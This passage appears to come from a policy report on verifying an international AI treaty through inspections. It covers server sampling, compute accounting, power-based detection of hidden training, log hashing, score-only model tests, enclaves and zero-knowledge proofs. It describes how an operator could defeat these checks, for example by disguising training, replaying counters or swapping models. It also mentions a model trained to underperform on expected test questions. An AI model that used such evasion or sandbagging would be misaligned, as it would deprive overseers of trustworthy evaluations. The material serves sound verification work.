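- a hardware engineer who can recognize chips and tell a working server from a fake;
- a network engineer who can explain the cabling and what it reveals;
- an engineer who has trained large models and can read the logs;
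- a security specialist to check devices, photographs and memory cards.

A leader and a logistics officer bring the team to six people, twice the size of a typical British team at a chemical plant. The training specialist would normally stay with the inspectors who review records. The hardware and network engineers could each accompany a group in the server halls.

The state would have the same trouble hiring these people as the inspectorate would. It could borrow them from universities, national laboratories or government AI institutes, and pay them to be on call. A university cluster would also be a good place to rehearse, because it has real servers and job logs but fewer commercial secrets.

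### Checking 12,500 servers by random sample

According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses sample sizes that give it a set probability of finding at least one defective item if a significant amount of nuclear material is missing. An AI treaty would also have to define how many missing chips are significant.

Suppose 1 percent of the 12,500 servers differ from the inventory. At eight chips each, these 125 servers hold 1,000 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than the hypothetical threshold for declaring a training run. If inspectors check 300 servers at random, their chance of finding at least one that differs is:

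**1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent**

At five minutes per server, one group would need 25 hours to check 300 servers, just over the 24 hours allowed at an OCPF. Two groups splitting the work would need 12.5 hours. Each group would need at least two inspectors, an escort and a technician to open the racks, so a second group is possible only if the host has enough escorts and technicians. If only 12 servers differ, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 25 percent.

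The result also depends on how inspectors draw the sample. They should choose individual servers rather than whole racks, even though checking whole racks would save walking. If the 125 servers fill 13 racks of ten, and inspectors check every server in 30 random racks, their chance of finding any of the 125 is about 27 percent. They should also choose positions in the building rather than entries in the inventory, which will not include undeclared servers. The host should learn the chosen positions a few at a time, and nobody should move hardware between rooms until the count ends.

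#### Honest mismatches

Honest operators routinely replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American computing center, where about 0.45 percent were replaced per year. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 chips replaces about 225 in six months. If an inventory of individual chips is six months old, up to 1.8 percent of servers could differ from it, and a sample of 300 servers would almost certainly include at least one that does.

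The operator should update the inventory when notice arrives and bring the repair records to the hall. If a serial number doesn't match the inventory, the escort can show the inspectors the repair record and, if possible, the faulty chip. The two sides should agree beforehand on what to do if there is no repair record, such as checking the rest of that rack.

#### Fake servers

A matching serial number doesn't prove that a server is real. Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of shipping servers to China and putting thousands of replicas in a warehouse in Southeast Asia. Two people allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that they did this before a US Commerce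 Department check in December 2025.

Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works. Some AI chips contain a secret key and can use it to sign a number that an inspector has just made up, which a replica can't do. The signature is good evidence that a chip is genuine when the adversary is an ordinary smuggler. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states, which might extract the key and use it elsewhere.

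Five minutes is probably enough to read a label and request a signature, but not to open a server and examine its chips. Inspectors could open 30 of the 300 servers. That would give them about a 96 percent chance of finding a replica if 10 percent of the servers were replicas, but only about 26 percent if 1 percent were.

A host that doesn't want foreign inspectors in the data hall could send the hardware to them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests taking servers to a neutral site after removing their storage. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrives in time was probably still in the country, but it could have come from a different building. Moving 30 servers for close examination is practical, but moving all 300 would disrupt the site much more than letting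 the inspectors in.

### How the procedure could fail

The most serious failure would be a data center that the state never declared, and good escorting could not make up for it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about ten megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They also cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities housing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, so most of the chips it hasn't located have known owners. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, do not.

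A developer given notice of an inspection at one building could also stop a prohibited job there and resume it elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. The duty to preserve data should therefore apply to every site the developer uses, and inspectors should sometimes visit two of them on the same day, which would require the host to provide two escort teams.

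Escorts could also come to depend on the company's engineers. Suppose inspectors ask to open a server, and a company engineer says this would crash a training run and lose a day's work. An escort who can't judge the claim has to repeat it, and the inspectors may conclude that the state is helping to hide something. An independent hardware engineer could ask whether a spare server could take over and when the developer last saved the model, since the run can restart from that point. If the last save was 20 minutes ago, the escort should ask the company to open the server.

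## Checking training logs and compute accounts

Counting servers shows how much computing a cluster could do, but to find out what it did, inspectors need the operator's logs and a way to tell whether they are complete. One way is to draw up a compute account, which applies the idea of the chemical material balance to computation by comparing the operations a cluster could have performed with those its operator declared.

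### The account for one cluster

Inspectors first work out what the cluster could have done:

**capacity = chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculations. It stays below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a cluster has 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. It would perform about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator declares runs totaling 4.0 × 10²⁵, that leaves 1.1 × 10²⁵ unexplained, or about 19 days of the whole cluster's work. This result depends heavily on the utilization figure.

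| Utilization | Capacity | Declared runs | Unexplained | Days of the cluster's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 40% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| 50% | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 33 |

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator has to show that the remaining unverified operations are too few for a violation. Under the hypothetical treaty described earlier, states must declare every run above 10²⁵ operations. The gap is just large enough to hide such a run at 40 percent utilization, but it shrinks by more than half at 35 percent, and the cluster passes.

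Chemical accounts are far more precise. The thiodiglycol account in the earlier example had a gap of 0.4 percent, compared with 22 percent here. An error of five percentage points in utilization changes the calculated capacity by an eighth, and no instrument measures utilization the way a scale weighs a drum. The error in operations also grows with the size of the cluster. For 100,000 of the same chips, five percentage points amount to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, nearly four times the declaration threshold.

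The account is more useful against very large violations. The example cluster could not have completed a prohibited run of 10²⁶ operations in those 90 days even at 75 percent utilization, but it could have completed part of one.

### Choosing the utilization and explaining the gap

An operator with something to hide would claim low utilization, because that shrinks the gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests assuming that the declared runs were efficient, since training commonly reaches about 50 percent utilization. But an honest developer with slow code would then have 33 days to explain. The proposed remedy is to help such developers run their code faster, which could be unpopular with governments that don't want to give technology away.

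A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones, so each declaration should state the format.

The operator could explain the gap of 1.1 × 10²⁵ in several ways.

| Possible cause | Evidence to check | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization was 35 percent, not 40 | Tokens per second in the training log, and a timed rerun on a few servers | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
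| The chips repeated calculations to save memory | The training code | Up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| The cluster stood idle for ten days | Power readings and repair records | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| The developer ran 200 small experiments | The scheduler log | 0.4 × 10²⁵ if each took 2 × 10²² |

The treaty needs a rule for the second cause, repeated calculation. Developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, so the chips perform more operations than the training requires. Making predictions takes about a third of the operations in training, so repeating all of that work would add about a third to the declared total. If the treaty doesn't say whether declarations include repeated operations, two honest developers could report the same run differently.

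### Which records to compare

A violator could give any of these explanations too, so inspectors need records to test them. Inspectors should ask who controls each record as well as what it shows.

| Record | What it shows | Who could forge it | What could expose a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Which job used which chips, and when | The developer or cloud provider | Power readings and customers' invoices |
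| Counters on the chips | Power, temperature and activity | Whoever controls the servers' software | A separate meter on the power cable |
| Separate power meter | When the chips were busy | Someone who adds an unmetered cable or generator | Electricity bills and a check of the wiring |
| Network counters | Data moving between servers and out of the building | Whoever runs the network switches | Monitoring devices that both sides have examined |
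| Saved checkpoints | Stages in a model's training | The developer | Rerunning the steps between two checkpoints |

If the operator says the cluster stood idle for 19 days, inspectors can check the claim against the electricity bill. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so 2,048 such servers would draw about 17 megawatts. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a data center's power drops toward 20 to 25 percent of its full level when its chips fall idle, or about 4 megawatts here. Nineteen idle days would therefore reduce the electricity use shown on the bill by about 6,000 megawatt-hours. The developer can rewrite its scheduler log in minutes, but the electricity company keeps its own copy of the bill.

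Power readings are a good indicator of whether chips were idle, but a poor measure of how much they calculated. An operation can take more or less energy depending on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage. A violator could run its declared work in a way that takes less energy, then use the energy saved for undeclared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these differences on A100 chips. A schedule designed to keep total energy use looking normal hid computation worth at least 41 percent of the machine's full-speed capacity. Their cautious upper limit was 116 percent, which exceeds 100 because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work.

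With the strictest extra checks, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. In the example cluster, that would be about 0.75 × 10²⁵ operations, or two-thirds of the gap, so even a perfect meter would leave much of the original question unanswered.

### Telling training from other work

Inspectors could also try to find out what kind of work the chips were doing during the unexplained time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 80 percent of its computing as inference (running finished models for users) when the whole cluster is training a new model.

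In 2026, researchers tested four ways of detecting training. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Rahman and Tajdari used the counters built into nine types of chip (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Kimpson recorded a chip's supply current while it did its declared work, then looked for departures from that pattern (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter for a whole data center and searched its readings for the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

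| Experiment | Data | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs | 98.2% classified correctly, with 3.1% of other work mistaken for training | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
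| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated readings | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | 13% of runs escaped for a full day under the best disguise |

The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect updates only a small part of the model and runs inference the rest of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98 percent. But the tests covered only disguises the researchers thought of, and a violator can keep inventing new ones.

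Disguises also take extra computation. The one that worked best in the simulated data center needed 93 percent more to reach the same result. A violator using it would get only about 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations' worth of training out of the gap of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Hiding from the classifier therefore leaves a larger gap in the account, which makes the two checks stronger together.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than the percentages suggest. If each of the 16,384 chips had its own monitor and raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 1,900 alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish that rate, however, and a large run uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore chips that raise alarms alone. In the simulation, other machinery with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. These experiments have not shown that the methods work on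 a real cluster of 16,384 chips.

Each method also depends on something the operator might control. An operator could make chip counters replay readings from permitted work while the chip does something else. A separate probe avoids this but needs access to the hardware, and probably continuous monitoring on site. Kimpson's method relies on a reference recording that hasn't been tampered with. When he added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches he used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault.

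Inspectors should therefore choose when to make the reference recording and look at the code running at the time. The escort team's training specialist should be present, because the code is more sensitive than the recording.

The limits on connections between chips mentioned earlier could reduce this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly only within the group. Inspectors could leave such groups out of the compute account. If half the example cluster worked this way, an error in utilization would affect half as much compute.

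### Proving that nobody changed a log

A developer that learns of an inspection could rewrite its logs to close the gap. Hashes, short codes that no longer match a record if anyone alters it, make this harder. Each day, the developer would deposit a hash of its log with the inspectorate, which can't read the log from the hash.

Developers can also link the codes. In the training ledger described in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so altering one entry invalidates every hash after it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed arranging training records in a hash tree, which lets a developer reveal some of the records and prove that they belong to the full set.

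The escort should make sure the developer adds a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects a log entry reads "Customer A, 512 chips" could hash that phrase and see whether the result matches the record's hash.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the log since the hash was deposited, but not that the log was true when it was written. If an engineer records a secret training run as "customer service" on 3 March and deposits the hash that evening, the false entry will still match in June. But the engineer has to invent it before knowing which days inspectors will examine or what the other records will show.

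Cankaya's devices, described earlier, would hash the traffic between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device for all data entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The device is a design, so its error rate is unknown.

### Testing whether a training record is true

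Inspectors can test the content of a training record by rerunning part of the training. They take one checkpoint, apply the declared code and data, and see whether they get the next checkpoint. The 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a version in which inspectors choose the parts to check while holding only hashes.

Also in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to expose invented records. Developers would start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a random order, and inspectors would check whether each checkpoint had partly memorized the data it should have just seen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls these defenses powerful but says they have had only limited testing. The defenses also fit reinforcement learning badly, because the model helps generate its own data during training, so developers can't shuffle that data in advance.

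*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a hash, or compact fingerprint, of the model at every update and reruns 1 percent of updates at random. The chance of rerunning at least one false update is about 95 percent if there are 300 of them, but only about 10 percent if there are ten. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the software almost always caught changes to the training data that were large enough to matter.

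The software made training up to 19 percent slower for the largest model tested. The same slowdown would add nearly a week to a 35-day run, and the 500-billion-weight model in the earlier example is 250 times larger than any model in the test. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't tamper with a protected part of the software that runs on its own machines. It is risky to assume this of a state, though it may be reasonable for a public leaderboard.

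A true record of one run says nothing about a second run that nobody recorded. Inspectors still need the compute account for that.

One large run could also appear in the records as several small ones. To check for this, inspectors can compare the hash of each run's starting weights with the hashes of the final weights from earlier runs. If two hashes match, the runs count as one. A violator could change a few weights to avoid a match, so inspectors should also ask the lab to show how it produced the starting weights for some runs.

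### What the logs give away

Training logs can reveal a developer's plans months before it announces them. The table lists some things an escort could offer inspectors in place of the most sensitive details.

| Detail | What it could reveal | What to offer inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Job names | Research projects, including failed ones | A code for each project, used throughout the log |
| Customers' names | Who is building what, and how fast they are growing | A code for each customer, with the names in a sealed file |
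| Model size and number of tokens | The design of an unreleased model | The total operations, calculated on a computer both sides trust |
| Detailed power recordings | Parts of the model's design | The classifier's result |
| Customers' prompts | Private or secret information | Only prompts that inspectors select, from records the customer keeps |

Each customer's code has to stay the same throughout the log. If the operator gives one customer a new code every week, inspectors can't see that a supposedly small customer used half the cluster for three months. The escort should never redact start times, end times or chip numbers, because the compute account depends on them.

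Escorts can also limit how detailed the power recordings are. Gargiulo and Kulp measured current ten million times a second, but their classifier worked nearly as well with 256 times less data. The host can reasonably ask for the slower rate, although a slower recording may still reveal something about the model.

Reporting only totals reveals the least to inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts that the operator could add up to show that no run exceeded a limit, without disclosing individual jobs. This depends on secure hardware to issue the receipts. Without it, inspectors have only the operator's word for the total and need to see some of the entries behind it.

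The inspectors should choose those entries at random, after the developer has deposited the hashes. Their chance of finding a false entry depends heavily on how they sample. Suppose the log has 5,000 lines and one false line hides the 19-day run. If inspectors pick 50 lines, they have a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. If they instead pick ten random moments on random chips and ask what each chip was doing, there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one moment falls during the hidden run, because the run used more than a fifth of the cluster's time. The second method is also better for the company, which has to open at most ten entries instead of 50.

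Inspectors who pick a false log entry need a way to tell that it is false. For each moment they choose, the escort should have the power reading, the network record and the nearest checkpoint ready to compare with the log. If one of these doesn't match, the escort can offer another ten moments from the same week before anyone asks for the whole log.

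## Testing model weights and code without removing them

Training logs and compute accounts help inspectors establish how a developer made a model, but inspectors have to test the weights to find out what the model can do. The host has to allow those tests without giving away a copy of the weights.

A few milliliters from a chemical reactor reveal only part of a process, and a competitor would still have to work out the rest and build a plant. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the whole model. A model with a trillion weights, twice as many as in the earlier example, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Anthropic limits uploads to guard against this, relying on the fact that weights are far larger than the text a model normally sends out, as Rinberg, Karvonen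 and colleagues explain. A leak could also do harm well beyond lost sales. If states sign a treaty because some models are dangerous, an inspection that leaked one would give more people access to it.

### Adapting the rules for chemical samples

Each of the main rules for chemical samples has a rough counterpart for weights.

| Chemical rule | Counterpart for a model | How well it carries over |
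|---|---|---|
| Plant staff take the sample while inspectors watch | Host staff load the model while inspectors watch | Poorly on its own, because the inspectors see only a file name |
| Software displays only the target chemicals | A test program displays only agreed answers | Well, if states can agree on the questions |
| Both sides keep sealed portions | Both sides keep a hash, or control a sealed copy | Well for a hash, but a sealed copy needs guarding |
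| Two laboratories analyze the sample | Two independently written programs test the model | Partly, because both run on the host's computers |
| US law keeps samples in the country | The weights never leave the room | Better than for chemicals |

Host staff should load the model because they know the system and because no outsider should type commands on a computer that holds the weights. But the inspectors can't tell one two-terabyte file from another, so the computer should calculate a hash of the file while both sides watch. This takes about 17 minutes at two gigabytes a second.

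A later team can use that hash to recognize the same weights, but it can't test them again if the developer has deleted them. For the largest models, the two sides could also lock an encrypted copy in a safe on site, with each holding half of the decryption key. The inspectors couldn't decrypt the copy without the host's half. The host could refuse to provide it, but the inspectors would report the refusal.

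The American ban on sending samples abroad causes trouble because the United States has only two designated laboratories. Testing a model requires largely a program, which inspectors can bring to the weights, so every state could forbid the export of weights and still allow an independent analysis. The drawback is that an altered computer at the host's site could falsify the results of two separate test programs, whereas two chemical laboratories each use their own instruments.

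### A test that returns only a score

A test with restricted output could work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the type of questions, the scoring rule and the pass mark.
2. The developer gives the inspectors a hash of the weights.
3. The inspectors choose the questions.
4. Host staff load the weights onto computers with no outside connection, and both sides check the hash.
5. The test program asks the questions, scores the answers and displays the total.
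6. Host staff erase the computers while both sides watch.

The developer has to commit to a fixed set of weights before the inspectors choose the questions, or it could adjust the model to suit the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for a test in which the developer proves its model's score without showing the weights. The method covers only the finished model, so it takes much less computation than proving how the developer trained it. It can test for knowledge, refusal of harmful requests or signs that a model has memorized particular data.

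A developer that expects a certain type of question could still train a model to do badly on it. The inspectors therefore need a large stock of unused questions, and should retire each one once the developer has seen it.

The two sides also need a way to handle disputed results. Suppose a treaty bans models that can answer more than 50 of 200 hacking questions, and a model scores 53. The developer says the program marked several wrong answers as correct. The escort could first suggest running the second test program, then let the inspectors read only the disputed answers. A few answers reveal very little about the weights, just as one compound's spectrum reveals little about a chemical process.

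### What a test program could leak

The test program has to read every weight to run the model, so the host needs to know that the program can't leak information. Suppose it displays whether the model answered each of 200 questions correctly. Those results are only 25 bytes, so copying two terabytes of weights this way would take 80 billion tests. But a program designed to leak information could use the results to encode a 128-bit encryption key or the number of layers in the model. If the program displays only the total number of correct answers, from 0 to 200, it can convey less than eight bits per test.

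A program could also send a message through its timing, for example by pausing after certain questions. Timing can reveal information by accident too. Anthropic warns that the time its proof system takes could leak information about the weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent preprint, adds that a failure can leak information if it depends on the model's hidden calculations. The host should therefore release the result at a fixed time. If the program crashes, staff should restart the test without telling the inspectors which question it had reached.

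The host's engineers should read the test program's source code before the inspection and build the program themselves. The inspectors should also build it and compare the hashes of the two builds, because the host might alter the program. The inspectors can keep the test questions in a separate text file that the host may read after the test.

Reading the code can't rule out a leak, because a skilled programmer can disguise a harmful instruction as an ordinary mistake. The limit on output is the stronger protection because it holds even if the engineers miss something. It works only if the computer has no other way to communicate, so the escort team's security specialist should check the machine for radios and spare ports before staff load the weights.

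### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer that even the computer's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what code an enclave is running. The processor calculates a hash of that code, adds a random number that the outsider just supplied, and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signed result.

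*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to tests of AI models:

1. The enclave starts from a program both sides know, creates an encryption key, and provides a signed report covering both.
2. The developer checks the report and sends the model in encrypted form.
3. The auditor sends its test code and questions, also encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one combined result.

The host already has the weights, so an enclave on the host's computer mainly protects the inspectors, who can keep their questions secret and get evidence that the agreed program ran. An enclave on a computer outside the host's control would also protect the weights, but few hosts would send them there.

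Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points to the manufacturer's signing keys and built-in software, and to "side channels", such as timing or power use, that can reveal what a chip is doing. Well-known enclave systems come from Intel and AMD, both American companies. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory would be relying on the host country's industry and on a machine in the host's possession.

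Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it would take six to ten years to design, certify and install new chips for verification. Existing enclaves are therefore more useful to domestic regulators and close allies than to rival states. Some developers may have enclaves anyway. Anthropic, for example, has studied them in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* as a way to protect its weights and its users' data.

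### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to those weights. It then runs the model and turns the calculation into a huge set of equations. The inspectors' software checks random combinations of these equations, and even one false step would almost certainly make the check fail. Unlike an enclave, the proof doesn't require inspectors to trust the host's computer or any chip manufacturer.

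These proofs used to be too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. In November 2026, Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, which they tested on a model with 400 billion weights, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its speed of about 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

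Other systems give up some secrecy. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces proofs for longer texts but doesn't hide the weights completely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reveals only a small part of the calculation and the weights used in that part.

| System | Largest model measured | Time to produce a proof | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
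| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations measured | Yes, by design |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, on average | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No, about 20,000 proofs would leak them |
| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion | Milliseconds | No, each proof contains some of them |

FlashProve is already fast enough for a short multiple-choice test. Proving a model's answers to a thousand questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Checking the proofs would take about 4.7 hours on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. The total is less than a tenth of the 96 hours allowed for inspecting a Schedule 2 site. The proofs would total about 19 gigabytes, which is large enough to hide part of the model, so the inspectors should check them in the room and take away only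 the result.

Long tests are not yet possible. A model trying to break into a network may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 at a time. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture and works only with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

#### Differences between the proven model and the real one

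FlashProve and Sable prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Developers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which chips round at each step. Small differences in rounding can change the model's next token, and then the rest of the reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice of token at every position.

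This matters less for a test score than for an exact reply. One model that Solberg converted to whole numbers chose the same next token as the original at only 86 percent of positions. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A treaty could therefore accept scores from a whole-number version if it allows a small margin around the pass mark.

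#### Errors in the proof software

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces and checks it. In April 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to show it had improved on a Google design for breaking encryption with a quantum computer. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited errors in Google's proof program without finding a better design. Google then corrected the errors.

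FlashProve has two checking programs, one fast and one slow. Its developers used Lean, a formal proof language, to show that the slow one accepts only statements covered by their security proof. The fast one has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Inspectors could use the fast program for all the proofs and the slow one for a random sample.

### Re-running part of the training

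Testing the weights doesn't show how the developer produced them. To check this, the inspectors can use the method described earlier for training records. They choose two neighboring checkpoints at random, and host staff re-run the training between them to see whether the result matches the later checkpoint.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes testing model weights and code in a data center that both sides trust, and claims this method can verify almost everything about a training run. But the developer would have to hand over the model's weights and design, along with its data and code. A host that doesn't let weights leave its site could instead offer a separate room there, with computers that the inspectors have examined.

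The inspectors also have to read the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer could submit a program that only appears to train a model. The program would copy the expected weights from a file labeled as data, so the result would match perfectly.

An honest developer may get a mismatch because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing identical results slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight chips. Large clusters often split single layers across several chips, where the existing settings for identical results cut the communication speed between those chips by 64 to 89 percent. The alternative is to accept small differences, which gives a violator some room to hide changes.

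Re-running is also slow. The 35-day run in the earlier example would have 840 segments if the developer saved the weights every hour. Re-running each segment would take an hour on the same 50,000 chips, or about 50 hours on 1,000. Checking eight segments on the smaller cluster would take nearly 17 days. If 5 percent of the 840 segments were false, the inspectors would have only about a 34 percent chance of finding at least one.

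Shorter segments would help, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from only the last 100 training steps. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy is about 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies take up 81 terabytes. The developer would delete older copies as training continued, so inspectors would have to make most of their requests during training, from a permanent office or over a secure line.

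#### Proving a piece of the training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer repeat a step on its own chips and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that randomly chosen calculations match the hashes it deposited during training. Inspectors would install a device on the network cables to hash the traffic between servers, so the developer couldn't simply invent a run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* had estimated that such proofs take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving the whole 35-day run on the same chips would take about 48,000 years. The proposal needs far less computation because it uses sampling. Its designers expect it to add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and think a working prototype would take about 36 months.

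These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centers, although many leading models use the first two. Since FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, no model could yet go through both kinds of proof.

Individual chips could also save a hash or copy of their part of the weights from time to time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects this to take one to five years. If the chips are secure, these records would give the inspectors evidence that the developer can't easily rewrite later.

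### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer could show inspectors a harmless model and sell or use a different one. Inspectors can start by comparing the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the final checkpoint in the training record. But developers often compress a model before customers use it, which changes the hash. *Attestable Audits* describes a way to compress the model inside an enclave, so that others know which original the compressed version came from.

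Even after a successful test, the inspectors don't know what runs on the developer's servers. Song lists substitutions that a customer would probably not notice, including a smaller model, a more heavily compressed one, and a different hidden prompt.

Proofs of randomly chosen replies could expose a developer that substitutes another model for the approved one. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, so proving every reply would take far too much computing. Proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the chip time. The inspectors should choose the replies after the servers have sent them, because otherwise the developer could use the approved model only when it expects a check. The developer would also have to serve the whole-number version of the model, or the inspectors would have to accept looser matches.

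Song proposes checking random pieces of the real floating-point calculation instead. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Inspectors could run a simpler check by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and sending prompts for several weeks before the visit. In the test room, host staff would load the approved model with the same hidden prompt and random seed, and the inspectors would see whether it gives nearly the same replies as the accounts received. Song notes that this kind of check requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Customers don't have these, but the host can supply all three in the room without letting the inspectors take them away.

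This check wouldn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally. For that, the inspectors would need to compare the hash of the weights on randomly chosen servers with the list of declared models.

### The Huawei review center in Britain

The best-documented precedent for supervised code review is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England. It opened in 2010 so that the British government could examine the Chinese company's telecommunications equipment. Its design combined company ownership with government control, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021):

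- Huawei owned the center through subsidiaries and agreed its annual budget.
- Staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it.
- Staff could do the core work only inside the center's secure premises.
- The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy.
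- The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the center could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The center had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year. Skadden (2019) noted that the board's 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. Li and Soo reported that the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain was managing the risks. According to Converge Digest, the next report described a flaw of "national significance". Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the center reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of its products that year.

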